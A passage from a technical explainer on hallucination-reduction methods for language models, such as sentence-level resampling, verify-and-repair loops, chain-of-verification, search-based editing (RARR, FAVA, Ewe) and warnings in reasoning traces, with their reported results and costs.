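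Rewriting makes the larger difference. Without it, SHARS discards a sentence for a single flagged claim, reaches its limit of consecutive rejections more often and abstains on about half of the questions. It also takes about 1.6 times as long. The versions without rewriting are more precise partly because they answer fewer questions, probably the easier ones.

With rewriting, Following's precision is 4.6 points higher than that of sampling at a higher temperature. By the same calculation as above, the difference in attempt rate can explain at most 2.7 of those points. Without rewriting, sampling at a higher temperature has the higher precision.

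SHARS also raised precision by 16 to 24 points with Qwen3-4B, and from 53.1% to 80.6% with a model already trained for factuality using the FactAlign method.

### Rejection by other scores

Systems can reject passages for reasons other than hallucination. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, used scores for harmlessness and for positive sentiment. STARS draws blocks with a fixed number of tokens and has a reward model, a model trained to rate text, score everything written so far. It accepts a block with probability

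min(1, exp((score − threshold) / β))

A block whose score reaches the threshold always passes, and one that scores lower may still pass. If the threshold is 0.8, the score 0.5 and β 0.3, the block passes with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. A lower β makes the rule stricter. The threshold starts low and rises steadily through the answer, which keeps the system from resampling the early blocks too many times.

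STARS sometimes accepts a block that scores below the threshold, which keeps it from getting stuck, since it has no limit on retries. This suits qualities that come in degrees, such as a friendly tone. For facts, it would let some flagged claims through, so a retry limit with a fallback is safer. Fixed blocks also suit facts poorly, because a block can end in the middle of a date. Quamar and colleagues note that reward models trained on complete text can misjudge partial text, and they chose models meant for scoring unfinished answers.

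GPT-4.1 compared answers from STARS and Best-of-N with ordinary answers. Best-of-N writes about ten whole answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and both methods used the same amount of computation. On one set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, STARS won 63 to 73% of its comparisons and Best-of-N won 64 to 75%, depending on the model. Across six models and three datasets, STARS did better than Best-of-N in 10 of 18 cases. With 300 prompts per test, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

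For hallucinations in long text, resampling sentence by sentence would work better than choosing among whole answers, because the system can keep the good parts of an answer that also contains errors. In the running example, an answer with 40 entities passes without a flag 0.1% of the time, so ten complete answers would almost never include an unflagged one.

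## Checking and repairing flagged text as it is written

Resampling relies on the model to produce a better sentence without help. A repair loop instead checks the claims in the flagged sentence, rewrites the sentence based on the result, and has the model continue from the rewritten version.

### One sentence through the loop

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) built such a loop by prompting a single model. Suppose the model has just written "Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1931."

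1. Ask the model to list the important phrases, here "Norwegian", "botanist", "Bergen" and "1931".
2. Score each phrase by the lowest probability among its tokens. If "19" had a probability of 0.9 and "31" had 0.4, "1931" scores 0.4.
3. Take the phrases with low scores, starting with the lowest, and ask the model for a yes-or-no question about each, such as "Was Marta Ellingsen born in 1931?"
4. Search the web with that question, and ask the model to answer it from the results.
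5. If the answer is yes, go on to the next phrase. At the first no, stop checking and ask the model to rewrite the sentence from the search results, which gives "born in Bergen in 1913".
6. Put the rewritten sentence in the prefix and generate the next one.

The lowest token probability is a better score than the average because later tokens are often easy to predict. A model naming the US president may give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe" it will give "Biden" a high one. If the interface doesn't reveal probabilities, the system can check every phrase, which takes about three questions per sentence.

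Step 4 has a variant without a search, in which the model answers the question from memory.

### What the checks caught and the rewrites repaired

Varshney and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022, write articles on 150 topics. They labelled the first five sentences of each article by hand and found hallucinations in 47.5% of those sentences.

Low probability was a weak sign of hallucination. Hallucinated phrases scored only about 0.15 lower than correct ones on average. For whole sentences, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.62, while random scores would get about 0.48, the share of sentences that were false. The researchers give no single recall figure for this signal. The 88% recall in their abstract comes from a test that checked every phrase by web search, whatever its probability, so checking only the low-probability phrases can't catch more than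 that.

| How the model answers the questions | Judged by | Recall | False positive rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | phrase | 46% | 25% | 48% |
| From web search | phrase | 88% | 32% | 58% |
| From memory | sentence | 64% | 39% | 60% |
| From web search | sentence | 86% | 48% | 62% |

Searching nearly doubles the recall for single phrases. It also flags almost half the correct sentences, because one failed phrase is enough to flag a sentence. The loop is therefore usable only if rewriting a correct sentence does little damage.

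Of every 100 sentences that the search-based check flagged in the repair test, 71 were false and 29 were correct. Rewriting made 41 of the false sentences true and left 30 false, a success rate of 57.6%. It kept 28 of the correct sentences true and made one false, an error rate of 3%, although according to the abstract, repair introduces no new hallucinations even after a false alarm. The labels record only whether a sentence is true, so a correct sentence that lost half its detail would count as unharmed.

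With the whole loop running, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%, a larger drop than you would expect from the results for the separate steps. If the check catches 86% of the false sentences and the rewrite repairs 57.6% of those, 24% of all sentences remain false, and damage to correct sentences adds nearly one percentage point. That total is about 10 points higher than the loop's actual result. Correcting errors early may have prevented later ones, but the design also allows the system to give the model the search results before it writes the next sentence, which would help by itself. The researchers didn't run the same checks on finished articles, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

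In one of three smaller tests, which covered ten topics, the loop reduced the share of hallucinated sentences written by Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, from 56% to 18%. Another test used 50 HotpotQA questions, which require combining two facts, and text-davinci-003 got 54% of them wrong. Adding search results to the prompt reduced this to 38%, and checking each reasoning step reduced it to 26%. Search results without any repair therefore achieved more than half of the improvement.

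In the third test, the system repaired the user's question. When asked "Why does Mars have three moons?", it searched for evidence and changed "three" to "two" before answering. It corrected 38 of 50 questions with false assumptions and did not change the meaning of any of the 50 sound ones. A false claim in the prompt affects the answer just as a false claim in the model's own text does, so the system should check the question before generation starts.

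### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

A "no" in this loop can mean that the evidence contradicts the claim or that the search found nothing about it. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, separate the two, as HaluGate does, by letting the model answer each question with True, False or Not Enough Information. They call contradicted claims intrinsic hallucinations and unsettled ones extrinsic. EVER checks all phrases in a sentence in parallel and then acts on the verdicts:

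- If the evidence gives 1913 as Ellingsen's year of birth, the model corrects "1931" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
- If the evidence doesn't mention Professor Dahl, the model rewrites the whole sentence "She studied under Professor Dahl", using the evidence and a note on which claim lacks support.
- The system checks the new sentence. Contradictions can go through further rounds of correction.
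- If a claim still lacks support, the system marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text. For a short question, it abstains unless it has another answer that passed the check.

Kang and colleagues examined 300 verdicts of Not Enough Information. In 65% of them, the search results didn't mention the matter. In another 15%, judging the claim required an inference from the evidence. In 9%, the claim was an opinion, such as whether a footballer had left "a lasting impact". The remaining 11% were mistakes, because the evidence did settle the question. Most of these verdicts therefore reflect gaps in the search results. Labelling the claims "Not sure" is accurate, while deleting them all could remove an unknown number of true statements.

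### EVER's results on biographies and multi-hop questions

The main test used FactScore to measure the factual precision of biographies of 183 people.

| Model | No checks | EVER, checking from memory | EVER, checking by search | Search results in the prompt, no checks | Search results in the prompt and EVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36.8% | 46.7% | 76.9% | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 47.5% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 87.3% |
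| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8% | 75.2% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 95.8% |

Scores rose by 3 to 10 points when the model checked its text from memory, and by 23 to 40 when it checked by search. Putting search results in the prompt before the model wrote did about as well as repairing the text afterwards, and adding EVER's checking and repair to that gained another 3 to 7 points. An operator with a search engine should therefore supply the sources first, then judge checking and repair by how much they improve on that result.

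Kang and colleagues don't report how many claims the biographies contained, so some of the gain may come from removing content. They also don't say whether sentences marked "not sure" counted towards the score.

On 500 HotpotQA questions, EVER raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of exactly correct answers from 32.6% to 34.7% with checks from memory and to 42.3% with checks by search. A method that retrieves documents between reasoning steps reached 48.4%, and EVER with retrieval before and after each step reached 51.4%. CRITIC, which corrects the finished reasoning as a whole, scored 40.3%. EVER with search checks beat CRITIC by two percentage points, which Kang and colleagues attribute to stopping errors before they spread, but the difference is only 10 questions, and they took the CRITIC figure from another paper.

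Repeating the repair made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies scored 94.5% after one round, 94.7% after two, 95.2% after three and 93.8% after four. Its HotpotQA results varied by about a point without a trend.

EVER also abstained less often than a model told to admit when it didn't know the answer. On TriviaQA, with web results in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo with that instruction declined 10% of the questions and answered 73% of all questions correctly. EVER declined 4% and answered 82% correctly, compared with 79% for a model that never declined. These figures are approximate because the paper's results for accuracy, abstention and trustworthy answers are slightly inconsistent.

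### Repair with newer models

Both 2023 papers used models that are several generations old, and neither seems to have a published replication on a 2026 model. The closest successor, *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025), includes GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Its system, Streaming-VR, uses a fine-tuned Mistral-7B to judge each new sentence and a second model to rewrite the ones it rejects. The rewriting model receives the question, the earlier sentences and any documents the first model had, but no new evidence.

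The table gives scores on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers, for models that answered without documents. The score measures how well a question-answering program can recover the correct answers from the models' text.

| Model that wrote the answer | Original answer | After GPT-4o rewrote the flagged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 29.4 |
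| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.4 |

The rewritten answers score almost the same whichever model wrote the originals, so their quality depends mainly on the model that does the rewriting. GPT-4o's own answers got worse, and Ko and colleagues suggest that the loop overcorrected answers that were already good. The token counts fit this explanation, since GPT-4o generated 62 new tokens for an average answer of 100. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, checked and rewrote its own answers, its score also fell, from 23.7 to 23.3.

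Repairing answers sentence by sentence gave almost exactly the same scores as rewriting the whole answer at the end. However, the researchers fed finished answers to the system one sentence at a time, so the model that wrote them never continued from a corrected sentence. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether early correction prevents later errors.

### A warning inside the reasoning trace

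The system can also leave the flawed text in place, insert a warning and let the model repair its own draft. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, do this for insecure program code. Reasoning models usually draft the code in their reasoning trace. In tests of six open models from 2026, 52 to 99.8% of the delivered lines already appeared word for word in a draft. SecReason checks that draft as follows:

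1. A parser follows the code as the model writes it and recognises when a statement is complete.
2. The system compares each new statement with a set of security rules. Rules that need more context run at the end of a function or code block.
3. When a rule matches, the system pauses generation and inserts a warning that names the flaw, quotes the code, suggests a fix and asks the model to keep the program working.
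4. The model continues from the draft and the warning together. The same rule can interrupt at most three times.

The researchers tested repair with two of the models, on tasks where at least one of five ordinary attempts produced working but insecure code. In the comparison method, the model received the same warning after it had finished, then wrote the whole response again. The figures are the shares of runs that delivered secure, working code.

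| Model | Test | No intervention | Repair after the answer | Warning during the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | CWEval | 14.4% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | SecCodeBench | 10.8% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | CWEval | 4.5% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | SecCodeBench | 8.6% | 77.3% | 81.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the warning itself, and delivering it early adds 2 to 6 points. The gain from early delivery was statistically significant for Qwen (p = 0.047) but not for Gemma (p = 0.078).

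The rules also caught 99.7% of insecure programs in this experiment because the researchers had derived them from code that the two models wrote for the same tasks. Rules derived from half of the tasks caught only 7% of the insecure programs in the other half. Standard public rules caught 37%. With the public rules, the share of secure, working code across both tests was 28% for Qwen and 23% for Gemma, compared with 80% and 88% with the tailored rules.

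False alarms broke fewer programs when the warning came during the draft than when it came after the answer. Han and colleagues tested this by altering some rules to match secure code. The share of programs that failed to work rose by at most 4 percentage points with SecReason, which warns during the draft, and by 5 to 11 points when the warning came after the answer. In a sample of SecReason traces, the model rejected the false warning outright in 45% of cases, checked the suggested fix against its plan in 38% and ignored the warning in 17%. When the warning arrived as a new instruction after the answer, the model accepted it in 75% of cases.

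### From insecure code to false claims

A similar warning for the biography might read, "An archive gives 1913, not 1931, as Marta Ellingsen's year of birth. Correct the year and keep the rest." The correct year is the most important part. When Han and colleagues left the suggested fix out of their warnings, the share of secure, working code fell from 80.5% to 60.3% for Qwen and from 88.3% to 62.4% for Gemma. A security rule can supply the same fix every time, such as passing a command as a list of arguments, but a wrong birth year has no general fix, so the system has to find the correct year before it writes the warning.

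A bare warning is likely to help less with facts, such as a birth year, than with code. Han and colleagues examined 187 insecure programs written under a prompt that stressed security, and in 72% of them the model's reasoning had already identified the vulnerability. But a model that never learned Ellingsen's year of birth can only guess again. The readiness to reject warnings could also do harm here, because a model that is confident in 1931 might dismiss a correct warning.

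Deleting the flawed code draft before inserting the warning made no significant difference for Qwen and lowered Gemma's result from 88.3% to 79.7%. The draft gives the model something to edit, and the final code replaces it. But if a false year stays in the trace, the model can copy it into the answer. The code experiment therefore can't settle whether to delete factual errors.

Checking facts also takes longer than SecReason's scans, which added at most 3.2% to the generation time, because it usually needs a search. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of this delay for mathematics. Its system extracts mathematical claims and checks them on the CPU while the model keeps writing on the GPU, so a claim that passes doesn't interrupt generation. A search could also run in parallel, but if it found an error, the system would have to discard or recheck everything written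 in the meantime.

Some of the design should transfer well to factual warnings, which can also quote the exact words in question and wait for the end of the sentence. Runs produced secure, working code 72% of the time when a warning interrupted a code block and 89% of the time when none did, although harder tasks could explain part of that gap. The method requires reading the full reasoning trace and inserting text into it, which rules out commercial interfaces that return only a summary.

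### Where the loop goes wrong

A badly worded validation question can let an error through. Varshney and colleagues give the example "What did John Russell Reynolds study at the University of London?" The question presupposes that he studied there, so the answer won't reveal a false university. EVER's prompt forbids pronouns in these questions, for the same reason that SHARS names the entity. Questions that combine several claims cause false alarms. One EVER question was whether a footballer's achievements in the Mexican league had earned him his national-team debut. The evidence described an early international appearance but not the reason for it, so EVER returned Not Enough Information. Separate questions about the debut and its cause would have shown which part lacked support.

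Rewriting can correct one error and leave or create another. In one example from Varshney and colleagues, the model wrote that the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith was born in London in 1929 and began his career in 1951. The rewrite corrected his birthplace and birth year but dated the start of his career to 1935 instead of 1930, because the evidence mentioned a race he won in 1935. In another, the model wrote that Harry S. Kennedy had been the 35th US president, and the rewrite changed the name to John F. Kennedy. The new sentence was true but no longer about the subject of the article. New errors also appeared in SecReason, where 58 of the 765 repair runs failed because the code called functions that the installed libraries lacked or used library functions in unsupported ways.

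A narrower repair prompt gives the model fewer chances to make such errors. The prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), a study of models that also process images, lists the flagged claims and tells the model to correct those that the input contradicts, keep those that the input supports and remove those that the model can't verify. The model may not add facts, and it may change unflagged claims only as far as coherence requires. The system should still check the whole rewritten sentence, including the parts that passed before.

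A correct repair can also contradict text that the reader has already seen. Suppose the biography said that Ellingsen published her first paper in 1951 at the age of 20, and no detector flagged it. If the loop later corrects her year of birth to 1913, she would have been 38, and the two sentences contradict each other. The rewriting model can detect this only if it is given the accepted text, as it is in Streaming-VR. The system then has to correct the earlier sentence too.

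Finally, the system can keep rewriting and rechecking a sentence forever. If the check wrongly rejects 48% of correct sentences, as the search-based one did, and its errors are independent, 11% of correct rewrites would fail three checks in a row (0.48³). In practice more would probably fail, because the same evidence would tend to lead to the same mistake each time. If two sources disagree, the model can switch between 1913 and 1914 indefinitely. A failed search can also cause a loop if the software treats it as a rejection. Mulakkayala and colleagues designed their pipeline to abort when a model or file fails, so that the fault can't count as a decision to repair. A live system could instead retry the search once and, if it fails again, treat the claim as unchecked. Since EVER gained almost nothing after the first round, one rewrite and one recheck are a reasonable limit before the system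 omits the claim or adds a warning.

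## Choosing between rewriting from memory and correcting from evidence

A model told that a sentence is wrong still needs the right version, which has to come either from its memory (what it learned in training) or from a source that the system looks up. Varshney and colleagues found that searching caught far more errors than asking the model to question its own output. But a search takes time and can return the wrong page, so an operator needs to know when memory is enough.

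### Errors that a model can correct from memory

Rewriting from memory is enough when the model knows a fact but didn't use it. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, but when asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. If a model never learned Marta Ellingsen's year of birth, a separate question only produces another guess. With the probabilities used earlier, that guess would be the false 1931 again in 40% of cases and the true 1913 in 30%.

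The Clinton example comes from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their method, CoVe, uses one model for every step and no search. Its fullest version works as follows:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers each question in a new prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers.
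4. In a further prompt for each question, it compares the answer with the draft.
5. It rewrites the draft, using the claims that agree with the answers.

The third step hides the draft because a model that can see a false claim tends to repeat it. To test this, the researchers had Llama-65B, an open model from 2023, write biographies with several versions of the method. The last two columns are estimates from the published averages.

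| Version | Factual precision | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Separate answers, then an explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Answering the questions separately added 2.9 percentage points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. The full method removed about half of the unsupported claims and only about 5% of the supported ones.

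The losses were larger on questions that asked for lists of people. Only about 17% of the names in Llama-65B's lists were correct, though the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. Checking with the draft hidden reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, with precision of 22% compared with 19% on a harder set of lists. ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated. A system should therefore ask "In what year was Marta Ellingsen born?" rather than "Was Marta Ellingsen born in 1931?"

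The comparison can also go wrong when the check question doesn't match the claim. In the paper's example, a draft dates the US annexation of Texas to 1845, and the check question is about when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, and the paper says the comparison should detect an inconsistency. But both dates are correct because they belong to different events, so a flag would be a false alarm.

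CoVe did worse in a later test with Llama-3.1. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used VeriScore to score long answers to four sets of prompts. CoVe changed the 70B model's score by between −2.5 and +0.6 points and lowered the 8B model's by 4 to 19 points. Precision was high, but the answers were often too short to include enough supported claims. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, so this test penalised omissions much more than the original one did.

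### Asking a model to review its own answer

A simpler way to use memory is to show the model its answer and ask it to look for mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* with three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. The model had no outside information about whether its first answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

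| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4-Turbo lost 1 to 1.5 points after two reviews. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the drop but didn't produce a gain. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

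Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, randomly guessing two of the other four would find the right one half the time, which alone would raise the score to 87.9%.

Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, s the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises only if

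(1 − A) × s > A × h, or s / h > A / (1 − A)

At GPT-4's initial accuracy of 95.5%, the right-hand side is 21, so a review that spoils 1% of the right answers would have to correct more than 21% of the wrong ones. A detector lowers this threshold because the system reviews only flagged claims. In the 40-entity example, 56% of the flagged entities are correct, so the review only needs to correct wrong claims at 1.3 times the rate it spoils correct ones.

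Huang and colleagues also found that taking the most common of several answers was a better use of the extra computation. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K problems from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% with nine. Debate among copies of the model, also using nine responses, reached only 83.0%. However, voting can't add knowledge the model lacks either.

The results for CoVe and for self-review don't contradict each other, because the methods and tasks differ. In CoVe, the model answers questions about single facts without seeing its draft, while in a general review it sees its whole answer and judges it overall. The drops in the table are on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, not biographies.

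Both studies used models from 2023, so their percentages don't apply to models that reason at length before answering. The evidence on newer models is mostly indirect. The reasoning models that Han and colleagues tested still repaired some insecure code when the warning didn't suggest a fix, but much less often than when it did. Researchers have disagreed about Huang and colleagues' general conclusion, and the title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) states the opposite. It is uncertain whether a separate review still lowers accuracy when the model has already checked its reasoning. An operator can test this on a particular model by labelling its answers right or wrong before and after a review, then counting how many wrong answers the review corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

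A model that rewrites from memory probably still can't correct errors caused by missing knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise warns that Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) can confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data.

### Editing a finished text from search results

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, designed a system that looks for evidence and changes as little of the text as possible:

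1. A language model writes questions that cover every claim in the text.
2. The system searches the web with each question and keeps the most relevant passage, up to four sentences long.
3. The model states what the text and the passage each imply as the answer to the question, and decides whether they disagree.
4. If they disagree, the model picks out the words to change and rewrites them. The system rejects very large edits.
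5. The system delivers the text with up to five passages as evidence.

The researchers measured attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, and preservation. Preservation is zero if the edit changes what the text was meant to do. Otherwise it is

1 − (characters inserted, deleted or replaced) / (length of the original)

Changing "1931" to "1913" in "Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1931." replaces two of 65 characters, so preservation is 97%. Deleting "in 1931" and the space before it would still score 88%, so a high score doesn't rule out lost information.

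The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor that used the same evidence.

| Text | Editor | Supported sentences, before → after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | RARR | 35% → 43% | 83% |
| Answers to factual questions | EFEC | 35% → 48% | 10% |
| Chains of reasoning | RARR | 25% → 32% | 85% |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 25% → 52% | 4% |
| Replies in a conversation | RARR | 13% → 28% | 78% |
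| Replies in a conversation | EFEC | 13% → 49% | 24% |

EFEC got more sentences supported, but often by shrinking the whole text to a single sentence. RARR kept most of the text but left more than half of the sentences without full support. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported every sentence, preservation was still 88%.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer a question, critique its answer using Google searches that it chooses itself, and then answer again. The cycle runs up to three times, stopping early if the answer no longer changes. With ChatGPT, the average F1 overlap with the reference answers on three question sets rose by 7.7 points. When the model had to write the "evidence" from memory, the gain was 2.3 points. With text-davinci-003, the gains were 5.6 points with search and zero from memory. These scores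 cover only the final short answers, so they don't show how much of the original reasoning survived.

CRITIC improved ChatGPT's score by 7.7 points, and by 12.4 points when it corrected only the wrong answers. Rewriting correct answers therefore did considerable damage, even though CRITIC could use a search engine. An accurate detector could prevent much of that damage.

CRITIC also gives some evidence for self-review. When ChatGPT wrote programs to solve GSM8K problems, correcting them with the programs' output raised accuracy by 5.7 points, and correcting them without it raised accuracy by 4.5. But correcting without the output lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy by 1.8 points.

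Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, trained a separate editor called FAVA. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into about 35,000 accurate passages, then trained Llama-2-7B to find and undo them. In use, the system works as follows:

1. It retrieves five documents from Wikipedia.
2. The editor marks each error and labels its type.
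3. For a wrong entity or relation, it suggests replacement words. It marks invented, unverifiable or purely subjective statements for deletion.

FAVA raised the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies from 66.7% to 70.0%, while ChatGPT lowered it to 62.7% when given retrieved documents and prompted to edit them, so access to evidence doesn't guarantee better corrections. FAVA also improved biographies by two weaker models, by 4.4 and 9.3 points. Part of the gain may come from omission, because FAVA deletes some kinds of claim and the main comparison doesn't measure how much text it preserved.

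*FRED* (2025) used FAVA's data with newer models. A fine-tuned Phi-4, a small model, detected the errors better than o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. This suggests that specialised training still helps with finding errors, but it doesn't show which model corrects them better.

### Updating the evidence during generation

Ewe, the system of Chen, Li and colleagues, changes the evidence while the model is writing:

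1. The system retrieves passages for the user's question and stores them in a memory with a fixed number of slots, separate from the answer.
2. The model writes a sentence while drawing on this memory.
3. The system pauses to retrieve passages relevant to the new sentence. At set intervals, it also splits the latest sentence into claims and checks them with Google.
4. If a claim fails, the system adds the evidence to the memory, deletes the sentence and has the model write it again.
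5. New passages replace the oldest ones, and the system doesn't have to reprocess the answer so far.

The table gives VeriScore results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Evidence | LongFact | FAVA's prompts | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Passages in the prompt | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Retrieving passages before writing provides much of the improvement, and Ewe adds another 0.9 to 5.9 points. With the 8B model, it adds only 0.8 to 1.6 points. The scores may favour Ewe because it checks claims during writing with VeriScore's own models, so it can avoid claims the scorer would reject. Agreement between VeriScore's verdicts and human ones was about the same for Ewe as for ordinary retrieval, but the researchers measured it on only 120 judgements.

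Ewe keeps the earlier sentences but none of the wording of a rejected one. To test whether the answers remained useful, the researchers had GPT-4o compare them with the 70B model's ordinary answers. GPT-4o preferred Ewe's answers about half the time, but it preferred answers generated with passages in the prompt only 37 to 49% of the time.

Giving the model supporting passages helped more than giving it a list of false claims to avoid. When given the list, the model sometimes wrote a false claim anyway and added a note that it was not factual. Deleting and regenerating flagged sentences helped slightly even when the model wasn't shown the checker's findings.

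### When evidence leads to a wrong edit

A system can mistake an irrelevant page for a contradiction. In one of RARR's errors, the text correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and the system changed NBC to MeTV. The third step of RARR prevents some of these errors. Without that step, a general page about ships spreading marine species in their ballast water led the system to change a sentence about how one starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef, even though the page didn't mention that starfish.

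Outdated pages are harder to notice because they may support the original claim. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a text names California as the top US producer of peaches. Searching with that sentence returned an article that agreed, while searching with "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California. A query should therefore leave out the answer it is meant to check. Ewe had a related problem when too many memory slots reduced its precision, probably because old passages stayed in memory after the text had moved on.

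A page may also describe another person with the same name. Suppose a search for Marta Ellingsen returns a page about a skier born in 1931. A four-sentence passage might give the year without mentioning skiing, and the system would confirm the false date. None of these studies measures how often this happens, but FAVA did better when its evidence included the introduction to the subject's own Wikipedia page. On one model's biographies, precision was 50.1% with that introduction and 47.0% with five ordinary search results. To reduce the risk, the system can add "botanist" and "Bergen" to the query and reject pages that match neither. It should use details that have already passed a check, since a false detail would lead it to the wrong person.

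Some true claims have no page to support them. Gao and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity", which is too obvious for most writers to state. RARR tends to keep claims it can't support, so it also keeps some hallucinations. FAVA's rules call for deleting unverifiable claims, including some true ones. EVER labels such claims "not sure", which avoids both errors but leaves the reader to decide whether to believe them.

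A correct edit can leave a later error in place. RARR corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Regenerating everything after the edit would avoid this.

A claim can be false even if a page supports it. Because RARR handles passages one at a time, two pages that give different years could each trigger an edit, and the text would keep the year from the last one. The system should compare conflicting sources before it edits the text.

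### A rule for choosing

The cost rule used to set the threshold also applies to rewriting. Let p be the probability that the flagged claim is false, s and h the same rates as for a review, and H the harm of spoiling a true claim relative to the benefit of correcting a false one. Rewriting is worthwhile if

p × s > (1 − p) × h × H

Varshney and colleagues found that rewriting from search results corrected 58% of false claims and spoiled 3% of true ones. At those rates, if 44% of flagged claims are false, rewriting them does more good than harm as long as spoiling a true claim is less than about 15 times as bad as leaving a false one uncorrected. If rewriting from memory, to use invented figures, corrected 20% of false claims and spoiled 10% of true ones, that limit would fall to about 1.6 times.

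The type of claim and the available source then determine the method.

| Flagged claim | Available source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A widely known fact | None | Ask an open question several times without showing the draft. Rewrite if the answers agree with each other and contradict the draft |
| An obscure name, date or number | None | Don't rewrite. Omit the claim, make it less specific or add a warning |
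| An obscure name, date or number | A page that clearly concerns the right subject | Change only the wrong words and check the new sentence |
| A fact that changes over time | Several dated pages | Use the newest reliable page and give its date in the text |
| A calculation | A calculator or program | Recalculate, then regenerate every step that used the old result |
| A relation between two real people or things | Pages that mention both but not the relation | Don't treat the pages as support. Add a warning or omit the claim |
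| An obvious general statement | No page that states it | Keep it |

Bao, Zhou and colleagues note in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025) that a model may be confidently wrong even when its repeated answers agree. If a wrong edit could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, the system shouldn't rewrite from memory. Even when the system finds a reliable source, it should show the source beside the flagged dose and let a qualified person make the change.

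## Counting the time and computation

Looking up Ellingsen's year of birth takes time, computation and often money. An operator has to count these separately. While a system waits two seconds for a search, for example, the reader waits too, but the language model does no work on that answer. Five quantities matter:

- the time to the first visible word, which is the wait that readers notice most;
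- the time per token after that, which has to keep up with the reader;
- the total time, which matters when a program needs the complete answer;
- the total computation, including drafts that the system throws away;
- the number of searches and calls to other models, which usually have a price each.

### The cost of one sentence

If a system checks every sentence, the average time per sentence is

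generation time × expected number of draws + checking time + flag rate × repair time

Suppose a model writes 25-token sentences at 50 tokens a second, so each takes 0.5 seconds. Checking a sentence against search results takes 2 seconds, and repairing it takes 1.5. If 30% of sentences are false, a probe with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28% of all sentences. Assume the search check would reject the same share.

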